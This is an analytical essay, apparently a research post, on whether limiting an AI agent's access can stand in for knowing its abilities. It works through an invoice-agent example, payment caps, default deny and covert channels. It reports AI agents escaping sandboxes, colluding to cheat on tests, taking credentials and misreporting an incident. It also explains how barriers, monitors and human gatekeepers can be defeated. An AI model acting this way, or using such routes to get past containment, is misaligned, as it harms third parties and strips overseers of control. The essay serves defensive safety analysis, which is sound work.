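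There is no agreed list of the capabilities that matter. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the International AI Safety Report both include deception, the ability to replicate and adapt without help, AI research, and a system's awareness of its own situation. The report adds persuasion, offensive hacking and several others. The code lists some behaviours, such as power-seeking, as well as capabilities.

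Researchers also disagree about what the listed capabilities consist of. They have not settled whether a system must be able to copy itself before autonomous replication and adaptation could lead to loss of control. Google DeepMind researchers grouped one form of deception with persuasion in 2024, then treated it as a separate area with its own subdivisions in 2025.

Even with an agreed list of abilities, nobody knows where to put the thresholds. In 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's was met if a model had already been used to speed up AI development substantially. One threshold is based on a job and the other on a result, and neither measures how close a model is to escaping control. Separate thresholds can also miss moderate abilities that are dangerous together.

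These are good reasons not to rely on thresholds today, but most of them depend on disagreement among researchers, which may be resolved. A more lasting reason for containment is that a model may have an ability nobody has thought to name. The disagreement is also worse for loss of control than for many ordinary harms, such as invoice fraud, where an accountant could list most of the skills needed.

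Stix and colleagues then turn to three things that people can decide: the deployment context, the affordances and the permissions. The deployment context is what a system is used for and the setting it is used in. Both matter, because a system that transcribes old documents for an army poses a much smaller risk than one that helps select targets, even though both are in a military setting. They count a context as high-stakes if a malfunction could have severe effects and could spread before anyone had time to respond. Their candidates are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research, and they would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

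| What people decide | Steps that Stix and colleagues propose | Applied to the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Judge whether the context is high-stakes; look for failures that could spread to connected systems | Paying a small firm's suppliers is probably not high-stakes, but the ledger may feed the tax return |
| Affordances | Ask whether each one is necessary; consider every action it could enable; allow for attempts to talk users into granting more | The agent needs the mailbox, ledger and payment service, but not a web browser |
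| Permissions | Grant the minimum; weigh the benefits of each against the loss of oversight; allow for attempts to talk users into granting more | The agent may read mail but not delete it, and may pay only approved suppliers |

They advise repeating this review at set intervals and whenever the risks change, for instance when a supplier replaces the underlying model with a more capable one.

The paper's worked example is an assistant that manages a person's email and can read, send and delete messages, download attachments, see the calendar, open the user's files and browse the internet. The paper removes internet access, because the assistant can answer mail without it, and deletion, because archiving is enough. It also suggests limiting file access to one folder that only the user can fill, and showing the assistant when the user is busy but not why. A designer can make all of these cuts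 by knowing what the job requires, without measuring the assistant's abilities.

But their checklist still includes questions about ability, such as what undesirable behaviour a permission would unlock "given the AI system capabilities" and whether the system can manipulate people into granting it more permissions. A follow-up question covers what safeguards are in place if it can. This replaces a measurement with a pessimistic assumption, which is sensible when an ability is hard to test. The owner can easily act on the assumption here by removing the assistant's means of requesting access, but that would be harder if the job required the assistant to persuade people.

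Stix and colleagues say their approach complements work on capabilities. They hold the reduction claim for now, but treat containment as a stopgap because they expect it to weaken over time. Anthropic's recent practice fits that expectation. In May 2026 the company wrote that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier.

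Developers can also try to suppress dangerous abilities in the model itself, but only in domains that someone has already identified. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes machine unlearning, a family of methods that do this for particular high-risk domains but also sacrifice some beneficial uses. Limits on access can stop even abilities that nobody has identified, provided those abilities need the access that the owner has withheld.

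### Limits that hold whatever the cause

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reaches a similar position from an engineer's point of view. It divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, which it calls the "blast radius". Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as models gain abilities and access. Anthropic therefore looks for ways to cap the damage.

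Defences inside the model depend on recognising the cause of a failure, whether that is a user, the model itself or an outside attacker, and they work only some of the time. On one test of resistance to hidden instructions, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when they had 100 attempts and could adapt. A limit on the environment does not depend on recognising the cause, because it keeps the agent from reaching a file no matter who wanted it or why.

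An Anthropic exercise shows why containment is useful. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent a harmful instruction that looked like routine work. The agent sent the employee's credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences had little to detect because the request came from a legitimate user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's file access and outgoing traffic would have helped.

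A limit that works whatever causes a system to misbehave may still fail against a more capable system, though the two kinds of independence are easy to confuse. A locked door that stops thieves, lost visitors and sleepwalkers may not stop someone who can pick any lock. Anthropic says that more capable models are better at getting round restrictions, including by routes that nobody thought to forbid. In April 2026 it held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the blast radius too high. Anthropic therefore makes only the reduction claim for whole systems, and a stronger claim only for particular resources such as credentials. It advises designing limits on the environment first and then steering the model's behaviour.

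Security agencies make a version of the argument too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint publication by six agencies from five countries, warns that systems may develop capabilities their designers did not anticipate, which makes it hard to assess the risks fully before deployment. It also says that an agent's privileges determine how much risk it can introduce, and advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access.

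One of its scenarios resembles the invoice agent. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement, gives it wide access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The agent's own skill hardly matters, because the attacker supplies any skill it lacks. So the owner could test the model perfectly and still not know how much harm could come through it.

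The agencies treat containment as a stopgap, at least in their concluding advice. CyberScoop quotes them as telling organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly and to put containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

### Choosing access for the worst case

None of these writers holds the replacement claim for a whole system. Some notation helps explain why the claim is tempting. Let c stand for a system's abilities and a for the access it has. Let H(c, a) be the greatest harm the system can do with those abilities and that access, and let T be the greatest harm the owner will tolerate.

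An owner who relies on tests estimates c and then chooses access that keeps H(c, a) at or below T for that estimate. If the agent turns out to be more able than the estimate, the owner has no guarantee. An owner who relies on containment makes no estimate and chooses a so that

max H(c, a) ≤ T,

where the maximum is over every c that the system might have. The unknown abilities are still in the formula, but the owner no longer has to know which of them are real.

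*Owner-Harm* (2026) defines an agent as harming its owner when its actions leave the owner worse off than before, by the owner's own valuation. H(c, a) can then be defined more precisely as the largest such loss over all the sequences of actions the system can carry out. A new ability adds sequences to this set and removes none, so H never falls as abilities grow, and the worst case is always the most able system on the list. Planning for every possible ability is therefore the same as planning for an extremely able opponent, which is close to what Babcock and colleagues do when they use the theory of drives as an upper bound.

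This definition counts only losses to the owner. If the agent cheats a supplier and the owner gains, H records no harm. A regulator would need a wider measure and would probably choose a lower level of access.

The owner only needs a number that H can never exceed, not the maximum itself, which may sound impossible to calculate because it covers abilities that nobody has thought of. The owner can sometimes find such a number by looking for a point that every harmful sequence has to pass through. Suppose three possible versions of the invoice agent could divert different amounts from an account with no cap.

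| Ability to divert money | Greatest daily loss with no cap | Greatest daily loss with a cap of €10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Moderate | €60,000 | €10,000 |
| Strong | €900,000 | €10,000 |

Without a cap, the owner badly needs to know which version the company has. With the cap, the likely loss still depends on the version, but no version, not even a fourth one far more able than the others, can push the daily loss above €10,000. The cap is a capability-independent limit, meaning that it bounds harm at any level of ability, provided the barrier behind it holds.

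The same reasoning can support a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the argument that a system is not capable of causing serious harm from the argument that it is capable but restricted. Evidence for the first argument has to come from the model, but the second already assumes the system is capable, so its evidence can be about the restrictions. The second argument still holds if later tests show that the system is good at forgery, as long as that ability doesn't help it get past the restrictions.

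### The payment cap

Suppose the company's bank accepts no payment above €500 from the agent and no more than 20 payments a day. The agent can then send at most 20 × €500 = €10,000 a day. This calculation doesn't depend on the agent's abilities, so it holds whether the agent misreads invoices, follows an attacker's instructions, or has planned a fraud for months.

Both limits are necessary. An agent restricted to €500 per payment could empty the account with enough small payments, and an agent restricted to 20 payments could empty it with one large one. The owner also needs a limit on time, because €10,000 is only the daily maximum. If nobody notices for five working days, the loss could reach €50,000. After a month of 22 working days, it could reach €220,000.

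How soon somebody notices may depend on the agent's abilities after all. The agent writes the ledger, so if the clerk checks nothing else, a skilful agent could delay discovery by making false payments look ordinary. The owner can reduce this problem by having someone compare the bank's statement with orders that the agent cannot edit. A simpler answer is another cap. If the bank stops all payments once the agent has spent €100,000, and only a director can renew the allowance, the total loss between renewals is limited however well the agent hides false payments.

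Experiments with AI agents support putting the limit at the bank rather than in the agent's instructions. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studied agents that had the technical means to act outside their assigned task. Several models did so. Those that held back did so for incidental reasons, such as avoiding a particular harm, rather than because the action was outside their task. The paper concludes that enforcement has to happen below the model, and finds that hard enforcement required no extra model calls and caused no delay.

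The same experiments show that this kind of enforcement, which checks whether an action is authorised, can't detect harm done through an authorised action. In one case, an agent misreported how serious its own incident was, and neither of the defences under test stopped it. The invoice agent could similarly send 20 payments of €500 to approved suppliers for goods that never arrived, and the bank would accept them all. The cap would still limit the direct loss that day to €10,000, but it wouldn't prevent the false entries in the ledger.

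### What the bound assumes

The figure of €10,000 a day is only as good as the assumptions behind it:

- The bank enforces both limits, and the agent cannot change them.
- The bank's software withstands anything that the agent, or an attacker using it, might try.
- Every payment the agent can bring about counts towards the limits, including payments through another account, another program or a member of staff.
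- Other agents and extra copies of this one share the same allowance. Ten agents with separate caps could lose €100,000 a day.
- Nobody raises the limits because the agent has persuaded them to.
- A payment does no more harm than its amount. A €500 payment to a sanctioned company could lead to a much larger fine.
- The owner has separate limits for harms that don't involve payments, such as leaked contracts or false records.

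*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) emphasizes that people and other software can turn a model's output into action even when the model has no direct access, and that narrow permissions alone do not establish safety. For example, if the agent sends the clerk a convincing query about an overdue bill and the clerk pays it from a different account, the payment never goes through the agent's capped connection.

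The owner can check several of these assumptions without knowing anything about the agent's abilities. The bank's contract should specify who can change the limits, the company's records show how many agents and accounts it has, and a lawyer can advise on fines. The owner doesn't need to repeat these checks just because the supplier releases a better model.

The agent's abilities could affect whether two of the assumptions hold. Whether the bank's software would withstand an attack depends on how good the attacker is, and whether a director would refuse to raise the cap depends on how persuasive the request is. An owner who relies on the €10,000 figure doesn't have to measure how well the agent can hack or persuade, but does assume that it can't do either well enough to change the cap.

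## Can access be limited without knowing which resources matter?

The owner of the invoice agent can see that the bank account matters, and cap payments from it, without studying the agent. But limits have to cover less obvious things too, and the main objection to containment is that the owner can't tell what those are. Whether something is a resource depends on what the system can do with it. Sheet music, for example, is just scrap paper to somebody who can't read it. An owner who doesn't know what the agent can do therefore doesn't know which things around it are resources.

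### Granted access and effective access

Let a be the access that the owner grants, such as the mailbox and the payment tool, and let c be the agent's abilities. R(c, a) is everything that a system with abilities c can reach when it starts with access a. It can be built up in steps. Start with a, and add whatever the system can reach by using its abilities on the things in a. Then do the same with the enlarged set, and go on until nothing new appears:

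R₀ = a

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ plus everything that abilities c can reach from Rₙ

R(c, a) is the set at which this process stops. It always contains a, and it can only grow as the system gains abilities or access.

The owner chooses a and can write it down, but the harm the agent can do depends on R(c, a), which nobody can work out from a alone. Stix and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or "could independently acquire", enough access and ability to cause a loss of control. Access that a system could acquire for itself belongs to R(c, a), even if it isn't on any list of permissions.

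The argument for containment therefore uses "access" in two senses. Its first premise is that a system can use an ability only through the access it has. This is true only if "access" means R(c, a), because an agent that finds an unlocked door can go through it whether or not anyone gave it permission. The second premise is that people can choose that access without knowing the system's abilities, which is true only if "access" means a. If "access" means the same thing in both premises, one of them is false, unless the owner can keep R(c, a) within a set of things that somebody has examined.

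A reliable outer limit on R(c, a) would be enough, so the objection doesn't prove that the owner must know c exactly. The dispute is about whether anyone can find such a limit without first knowing a good deal about what AI systems can do.

### Counting what the invoice agent can reach

Suppose the owner lets an agent read the accounts mailbox, write entries in the ledger, pay approved suppliers and send queries to one clerk. Compare three agents with exactly these permissions, called the matcher, the writer and the engineer. The matcher can read documents, including scans, and copy figures into fields. The writer can also compose text that influences a particular reader. The engineer can do all of this and also work out how unfamiliar software and machines respond to its actions. Five other resources are close by.

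| Nearby resource | Ability needed to use it | Matcher | Writer | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential prices in contracts attached to old emails | Reading scans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suppliers, who see the reference text on each payment | Composing a message | No | Yes | Yes |
| The clerk's power to approve new suppliers | Persuading the clerk | No | Yes | Yes |
| A program that reads the ledger nightly and orders stock | Working out how the program responds to entries | No | No | Yes |
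| Other programs on the same server | Causing and noticing small changes in the server's behaviour | No | No | Yes |
| **Total within reach** | | **1** | **3** | **5** |

The owner's settings are the same in all three columns, but the agent can reach one, three or five extra resources depending on the column. For example, the owner barred the agent from writing to suppliers. That rule stops the matcher, but the writer can still send suppliers a short message in the line of text that every payment includes.

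The totals understate the difference because resources can be combined. Five resources can form 26 combinations of two or more, three can form only four, and one can form none. Most combinations are probably harmless. But an agent that could both get a false supplier approved and make the stock program order from it could commit a fraud that neither resource allows alone.

An owner who knew that the agent was a matcher could ignore four of the five rows, but one who doesn't know can assume the worst by treating every agent as an engineer and dealing with all five. That works well for the resources in the table, but it lists only resources that somebody has thought of. An agent with an ability that nobody has named may be able to use a sixth resource, and assuming the worst about the other five won't reveal it.

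### Resources that designers overlooked

Designers have overlooked resources even in experiments with no intelligent adversary. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. A program produced random configurations, tried each on the real chip, kept and altered the better ones, and repeated this for thousands of generations. Thompson allowed the circuit 100 of the chip's cells and no clock, the regular pulse that keeps the parts of most digital circuits in step. Without a clock the task looks close to impossible for a human designer, because the cells respond in billionths of a second, far faster than the tones oscillate.

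Evolution produced a working circuit. Thompson could hold roughly two-thirds of the cells at a constant value without affecting how it performed. A few of the other cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit did worse when Thompson held them constant. They must have influenced their neighbours through some physical property that the chip's designers had tried to make irrelevant. The circuit also did worse when Thompson loaded the same configuration onto a different part of the chip.

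Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, reported an even odder result in 2002. They used evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal, from transistors on a reconfigurable board. Some of the circuits that scored well didn't oscillate, but picked up and amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, using the board's tracks as an aerial. In the terms used above, *a* contained no input, but R(*c*, *a*) included the radio waves in the room.

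Both search processes optimized only for a higher score, without any understanding of physics. So a system doesn't need to be more intelligent than experts to find a resource they have missed. Searching in a different way may be enough, if the score depends only on results.

This evidence may not apply directly to language models. The evolutionary search made thousands of attempts, each of them scored, and changed the hardware itself. The invoice agent works through many layers of software and gets no reward for discovering electrical effects. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that the agent would build a radio, but much stronger evidence that a designer's list of a machine's inputs can be wrong. Babcock and colleagues mention turning ordinary hardware into a radio as one of the "extreme strategies" that futurists had imagined, and grant that such attacks may seem unlikely, but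 Bird and Layzell's circuits had accidentally worked as radio receivers fifteen years earlier.

Programs can also leak information on purpose. Suppose a customer runs somebody else's program on private data and wants the results without the program's author learning anything. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) sorts the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places where the program can write something for another program to read later. Legitimate channels are ones the service has to have, such as the bill, whose amount could encode some of the customer's data. Covert channels are things not meant for communication at all, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

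Lampson thought the number of channels in an operating system was surprisingly large but finite, so a designer would have to list and block every one. But he conceded that there is probably no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. This is essentially the objection to containment, made about ordinary programs half a century ago. Mathematical proof doesn't necessarily remove the objection, because a proof that a system satisfies a model of secrecy covers only the channels the model represents. One researcher had just proved that the core of an operating system satisfied a standard model of this kind when it emerged that information could still leak.

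Where closing a covert channel is impractical, Lampson suggested limiting how much information it can carry. This can be done without knowing the program's abilities, but someone must first notice that the channel exists. Suppose the invoice agent makes 20 payments a day, and the invoices fix every amount, recipient and reference, but the agent chooses the order. There are 20! possible orders, or about 2.4 × 10^18, so the order can carry at most log₂(20!) ≈ 61 bits a day to someone who sees all the payments. That is enough for two eight-digit account numbers, and no agent can send more this way, however clever its encoding. If the bank sorts the payments alphabetically before releasing them, the limit falls to zero.

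### The reply from default deny

The strongest answer to the objection is that the owner doesn't have to work out which resources are dangerous. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that security engineers still use, including least privilege and the rule now known as default deny. An owner who follows both identifies what invoice processing needs and denies access to everything else, including resources nobody has recognized as dangerous.

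This makes the owner's task much smaller. Suppose the company's network has 5,000 files, machines and accounts that an agent might reach, and the job needs six of them. To list the forbidden items, the owner has to judge all 5,000 against abilities that nobody has measured, but listing the permitted items requires judging only six. Someone who misjudges one item in a hundred would make about 50 mistakes over the whole network but have a 94% chance of making none over the six.

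Mistakes are also easier to find in a system of permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that an error there tends to block something the user needs, and the user soon complains, whereas an error in a system of exclusions tends to leave something open, which may go unnoticed in normal use. If the agent can't open the orders folder, suppliers will complain within weeks that they haven't been paid. But its work will look the same whether or not it can also open the payroll folder.

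OpenAI has applied the rule to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company now trains its most advanced models on an "offline world" of saved web pages instead. Because OpenAI withheld every live site, it didn't have to decide which ones a model might misuse.

Under least privilege, the access an agent should have depends on its abilities as well as its job. An agent that is poor at arithmetic needs a calculator, and one that reads scans badly may need access to the original orders. This dependence on ability is fairly harmless, because the owner can start with too little access and add more when invoices go wrong, which requires only what the owner can learn from a month's trial. But failures only give the owner reasons to add access. When a better model no longer needs the calculator, nothing goes wrong,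 so nobody is prompted to remove it.

Default deny therefore seems to answer the objection for everything the owner withholds, as long as the barrier holds. But R(c, a) may still differ from a, because the agent can start from the six permitted items, and what it can reach from them depends on what they do and what else they connect to.

### When an allowed resource grants too much

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that data had left one of its sandboxes through an approved destination, although the sandbox had worked as designed. The company had thought of its list of approved destinations as a filter on where an agent could connect, and the incident led it to treat each entry as a "capability grant" covering every function the destination offers.

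Suppose the invoice agent's owner approves four services that each offer 50 functions. The agent can then use 200 functions, though its job needs only six. The owner can fix this by applying default deny to functions too. Even then, the agent may be able to use a permitted function on records unrelated to its job. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, describes a gym-booking agent that was limited in which service it could call, but not in whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there, and says that a sandbox controls only the first.

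The owner can keep narrowing access, from services to functions, then to records, and finally to the contents of each field. A payment reference of 18 letters, digits and spaces has about 10^28 possible values, but just one if the bank accepts only the number on the matching invoice. The agent's writing skill then no longer matters, because the agent can't choose what to enter.

Some fields, however, have to accept free text. The agent sends queries to the clerk because invoices go wrong in ways the owner didn't foresee, so a fixed menu of questions would miss some of the cases where a query is most useful. What an agent can achieve through free text depends on how well it writes and on who reads it. Default deny can restrict who receives the text, but it provides no general way to separate harmless sentences from harmful ones.

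A very short list of permitted connections can still grant too much access. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, recounts that OpenAI's agents used their only permitted outside connection as a place to meet. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI cut its models' connections further but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, agents testing these services found flaws that gave them limited internet access in almost all of them. OpenAI had deliberately tried to remove unnecessary connections, yet nearly all of those it kept still gave more access than it intended. Because the flaws were in software, an owner might reasonably blame the barrier instead of the list.

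The access that an allowed resource gives can also change after the owner approves it. Anthropic warns that a tool on somebody else's servers may start behaving differently at any time, so a decision to trust it can go out of date. If the company's accounting service adds a button for emailing statements to suppliers, the invoice agent may gain a way to write to them. R(c, a) would then grow even though neither the owner's list nor the agent had changed.

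### Connections that no list mentions

A list of permissions covers things a program must request access to, such as a file or a network address. Programs on the same computer also share a processor, memory and a power supply. A program affects these just by running, without making a request that the system could refuse.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes tests in which agents in separate sandboxes communicated through shared hardware. OpenAI had asked the agents to look for such channels. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* adds that in most of the tests OpenAI pointed the agents to the channel or told them how to use it, and that most of the channels were slow and hard for models to exploit. The tests therefore show that a connection can exist where the permissions allow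 none, but they provide much less evidence about whether an agent doing ordinary work would find one.

How much a hidden channel matters depends on what the owner is trying to prevent. The channel carries only information, so an agent can't move money through it, and an agent with no partner at the other end gains nothing from it. But suppose the company uses one agent to pay invoices and another to check them. If one submitted invoice in 100 is false and the checker, working independently, misses one false invoice in 100, then one submitted invoice in 10,000 is false and gets paid. If the two agents can coordinate through a hidden channel, the checker could pass every false invoice, and the rate could rise to one in 100.

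Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended minimising what users share, a principle they called least common mechanism, because anything shared may carry information between them. The invoice agent's owner could follow this principle by giving the agent its own computer. That would remove the processor and memory as channels, but the computer might still share a power supply or a network with others. Each separation removes a connection that somebody has identified, and the evolved circuits suggest there may be others. Complete isolation would remove them all, but Lampson thought it impractical even for ordinary programs, and the invoice agent has to send information out to pay suppliers.

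Other connections run through the agent's output, and these are easier to trace. The owner may have recorded that the agent can write in the ledger, but not who reads it. *AI agents need boundaries they can't override*, a commentary by security researchers in SC Media, argues that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on what an agent produces. The researchers had studied seven cases in which restricted coding agents got past their limits through trusted software outside the sandbox.

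The owner of the invoice agent could learn about the stock-ordering program by asking the IT department which programs read the ledger, without testing the agent. Checking each entry before the stock-ordering program acts on it would protect the company whether the agent is a matcher or an engineer. The owner can find this part of R(c, a) by studying the company, even though it depends on c.

### Considering every action

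Stix and colleagues sensibly advise considering every action that an affordance could enable. But an affordance enables an action only for a system that can perform it, so their advice brings back the uncertainty about capabilities that they hoped to avoid. One of their examples is access to creating cloud accounts and managing credentials, which could let a system allocate computing resources to itself or increase its own privileges. The matcher could do almost nothing with the same access.

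The advice does change what the owner needs to know. The owner has to know what any agent could do with a ledger, rather than what this particular agent can do, which means combining R(c, a) over every possible c. In one respect this is harder than testing a single agent, since it covers all of them, but it doesn't require detecting abilities that a model has failed to show or has hidden. An accountant who has spent years investigating fraud knows a great deal about what skilled people do with ledgers, and most of that knowledge will still apply when the supplier replaces the model.

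The accountant's knowledge does not cover actions that no person has performed. An AI system may find some of these, as evolution did on Thompson's chip. One way to look for them is to use AI systems. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These exercises search R(c, a) directly for the most capable c that the company has. A route that the models find is open to any system at least as capable. If they find none, a more capable model still might, so OpenAI has to repeat the search with each new generation.

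### The knowledge that default deny removes

Under default deny, the owner can skip some questions entirely but must still answer others, many of which are about the company or its equipment rather than the agent.

| Question | Does the owner still need an answer? | Where an answer could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Which withheld resources are dangerous? | No, if the barrier holds | |
| What could the agent do with them? | No, if the barrier holds | |
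| What access does the job require? | Yes | The job itself, and a trial that starts with too little access |
| What could a very able system do with each allowed resource? | Yes | Security and fraud specialists; tests with the strongest models |
| Who or what acts on the agent's output? | Yes | The company's records |
| What does the agent share with other systems? | Yes, if secrecy or independent checking matters | An inventory of equipment, which may be incomplete |
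| Could the agent get through the barrier? | Yes | Evidence about both the barrier and the agent's abilities |

Limiting access can't replace knowing what an AI system will be able to do, because to choose the limits, the owner has to know or assume something about what a capable system could do with the resources it is allowed to use. But it does reduce how much the owner needs to know, since the owner can stop worrying about thousands of other resources and every ability that needs one of them.

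The size of the reduction depends on how narrow the permitted resources can be. An invoice agent can do most of its work with fixed references, numerical entries and a short list of recipients, and a careful person could review nearly everything those allow. A coding agent, however, has to run programs that it writes itself. Reviewing everything this allows would mean considering almost everything the computer can do, so an owner who permits it avoids far fewer questions about the agent's abilities.

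## Can a boundary hold a system of unknown ability?

Suppose the owner has chosen the right boundary, so the invoice agent has the six resources its job needs and a barrier separates it from everything else. All of the guarantees so far depend on that barrier holding, which depends on both how well it is built and what the agent behind it can do.

An owner who doesn't know a system's abilities can still rely on a barrier if, for every set of abilities the system might have, the chance of it getting past the barrier in, say, a year of use is tiny. But for many barriers that chance rises with ability, so nobody can judge whether they are strong enough without some idea of what the system can do.

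### A container for more than its designers expect

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues wanted a container that would stay secure even with an AGI "significantly more intelligent than anticipated", since its purpose is to hold systems that nobody fully understands. But they say that developers must decide whom the system may communicate with and how, and that the right policy depends on how intelligent the developers think the system is. Above some level of intelligence, developers shouldn't let an untrusted system hold two-way conversations. At a still higher level, they should treat even its log files with great care.

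Developers most need a container that can withstand unexpected abilities when they can't reliably judge the system's intelligence, but without that judgment they don't know which policy to choose. The paper reduces this problem by separating the mechanism from the policy, so that the container enforces whatever rules the developers set. But even a flawless container will enforce a bad rule. If developers underestimate how persuasive a system is and let it chat with staff, the container will deliver all of its messages.

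A safety margin for a system that is "more intelligent than anticipated" also depends on an estimate of its intelligence, and a generous margin over a poor estimate may still be too small. Developers could do without an estimate by applying the strictest policy to every system. One policy that the paper discusses limits the system's output to a few multiple-choice answers. Ten answers with four options each carry 20 bits, however intelligent the system is. Babcock and colleagues call this effective but say it would severely hamper the system's usefulness. They thought that light measures, which take about as much effort as using a software library, were enough for the research of 2016, but probably not for a system that had shown it could improve itself. So developers still need a rough estimate of ability to tell which side of a few thresholds a system is on, but they don't need to know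 everything it can do.

### Barriers that ability weakens

Greater ability helps against some barriers and is useless against others, as a few that the invoice agent's owner might use illustrate.

| Barrier | What could defeat it | Would a more able agent have a better chance? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's environment does not contain the bank key | A colleague who copies the key there by mistake | No |
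| The bank refuses the day's 21st payment | A flaw in the bank's software | Yes, although no agent can change the arithmetic |
| No cable links the payroll computer to the agent's network | A technician who connects one to fix a fault | No |
| A software sandbox blocks other files and programs | A flaw that nobody has found yet | Yes |
| A second AI model reads the agent's reasoning and raises alarms | Reasoning that is convincing but wrong | Yes |
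| The clerk turns down unusual requests | Persuasion | Yes |

Most barriers that work equally well against more capable AI systems rely on something being absent. For example, no agent can read a key from a folder that doesn't contain it, however skilled the agent is. But software or people usually have to keep the key out of the folder, so this kind of barrier tends to depend on another that is less effective against more capable systems.

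The owner can reduce this dependence but can't remove it. An agent that can send the bank only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount has very few ways to attack the bank's software. Tests on virtual machines, which make one computer behave like several separate ones, suggest that giving an agent less to attack helps contain it. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who found that GPT 5.6-Cyber could defeat an ordinary virtual machine. The tester concluded that off-the-shelf products can't contain a modern agent with hacking skills because they have too many features for it to attack. A reader's comment under the post quotes another result, apparently from the same tester, on a virtual machine designed for security with far fewer features. The agent froze the computer but couldn't escape, though the tester thought it might have with more time.

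Babcock and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that people were still finding ways out of the leading software products of this kind. AI agents now find them too, so the release of a better model can weaken a barrier that nobody has changed.

People can also be weak barriers. Babcock and colleagues cite a role-playing experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played a confined AGI and persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to release it, despite their financial incentive to refuse. Others repeated the result. These were games, so they are poor evidence of how often a real gatekeeper would give in, but they suggest that telling somebody to refuse isn't enough.

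### Two assumptions that failed in 2026

In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had wrongly assumed that its models could not defeat the software that isolated them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running an internal research model did most of the damage. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

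The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work, and so achieved far more than any one of them could have alone. Testing a barrier against a single agent may therefore reveal little about how well it would hold against many that share discoveries.

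An agent had first reached the internet on 26 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity at the time. The people who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how significant it was. They fixed the weaknesses they found, but by 8 July agents had found another way out. The alert that led OpenAI to the full story came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended access. For models this capable, F must have been close to 1, and fixing individual flaws made little difference because the models could find others within days.

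OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models reached the internet and entered the systems of three organisations. A misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside partner that built the tests, knew. In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The models used only basic methods, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything.

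Anthropic corrected this account in September, reporting that its first review had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. By September, however, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing this, and that the models had been reckless. It still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

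A missing barrier is much easier to find than a weak one. An owner who knows nothing about the agent can still check for an open connection by running a simple program that tries to reach an outside address. Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand could have helped prevent its incidents. The same check might have found nothing wrong at OpenAI, where a system could get out only by exploiting flaws in the software.

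In both cases the companies had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, which left containment as the main safeguard. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now trains them without live internet access and monitors them in most of the settings where they run.

### Layers and what they have in common

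Defence in depth is the engineering term for using several overlapping safeguards. In the design that Babcock and colleagues propose, a system has to break an inner layer before it can attack the next one, and alarms give the developers time to shut it down. Babcock and colleagues warn that some routes, such as output that influences the world directly, would let the system skip layers.

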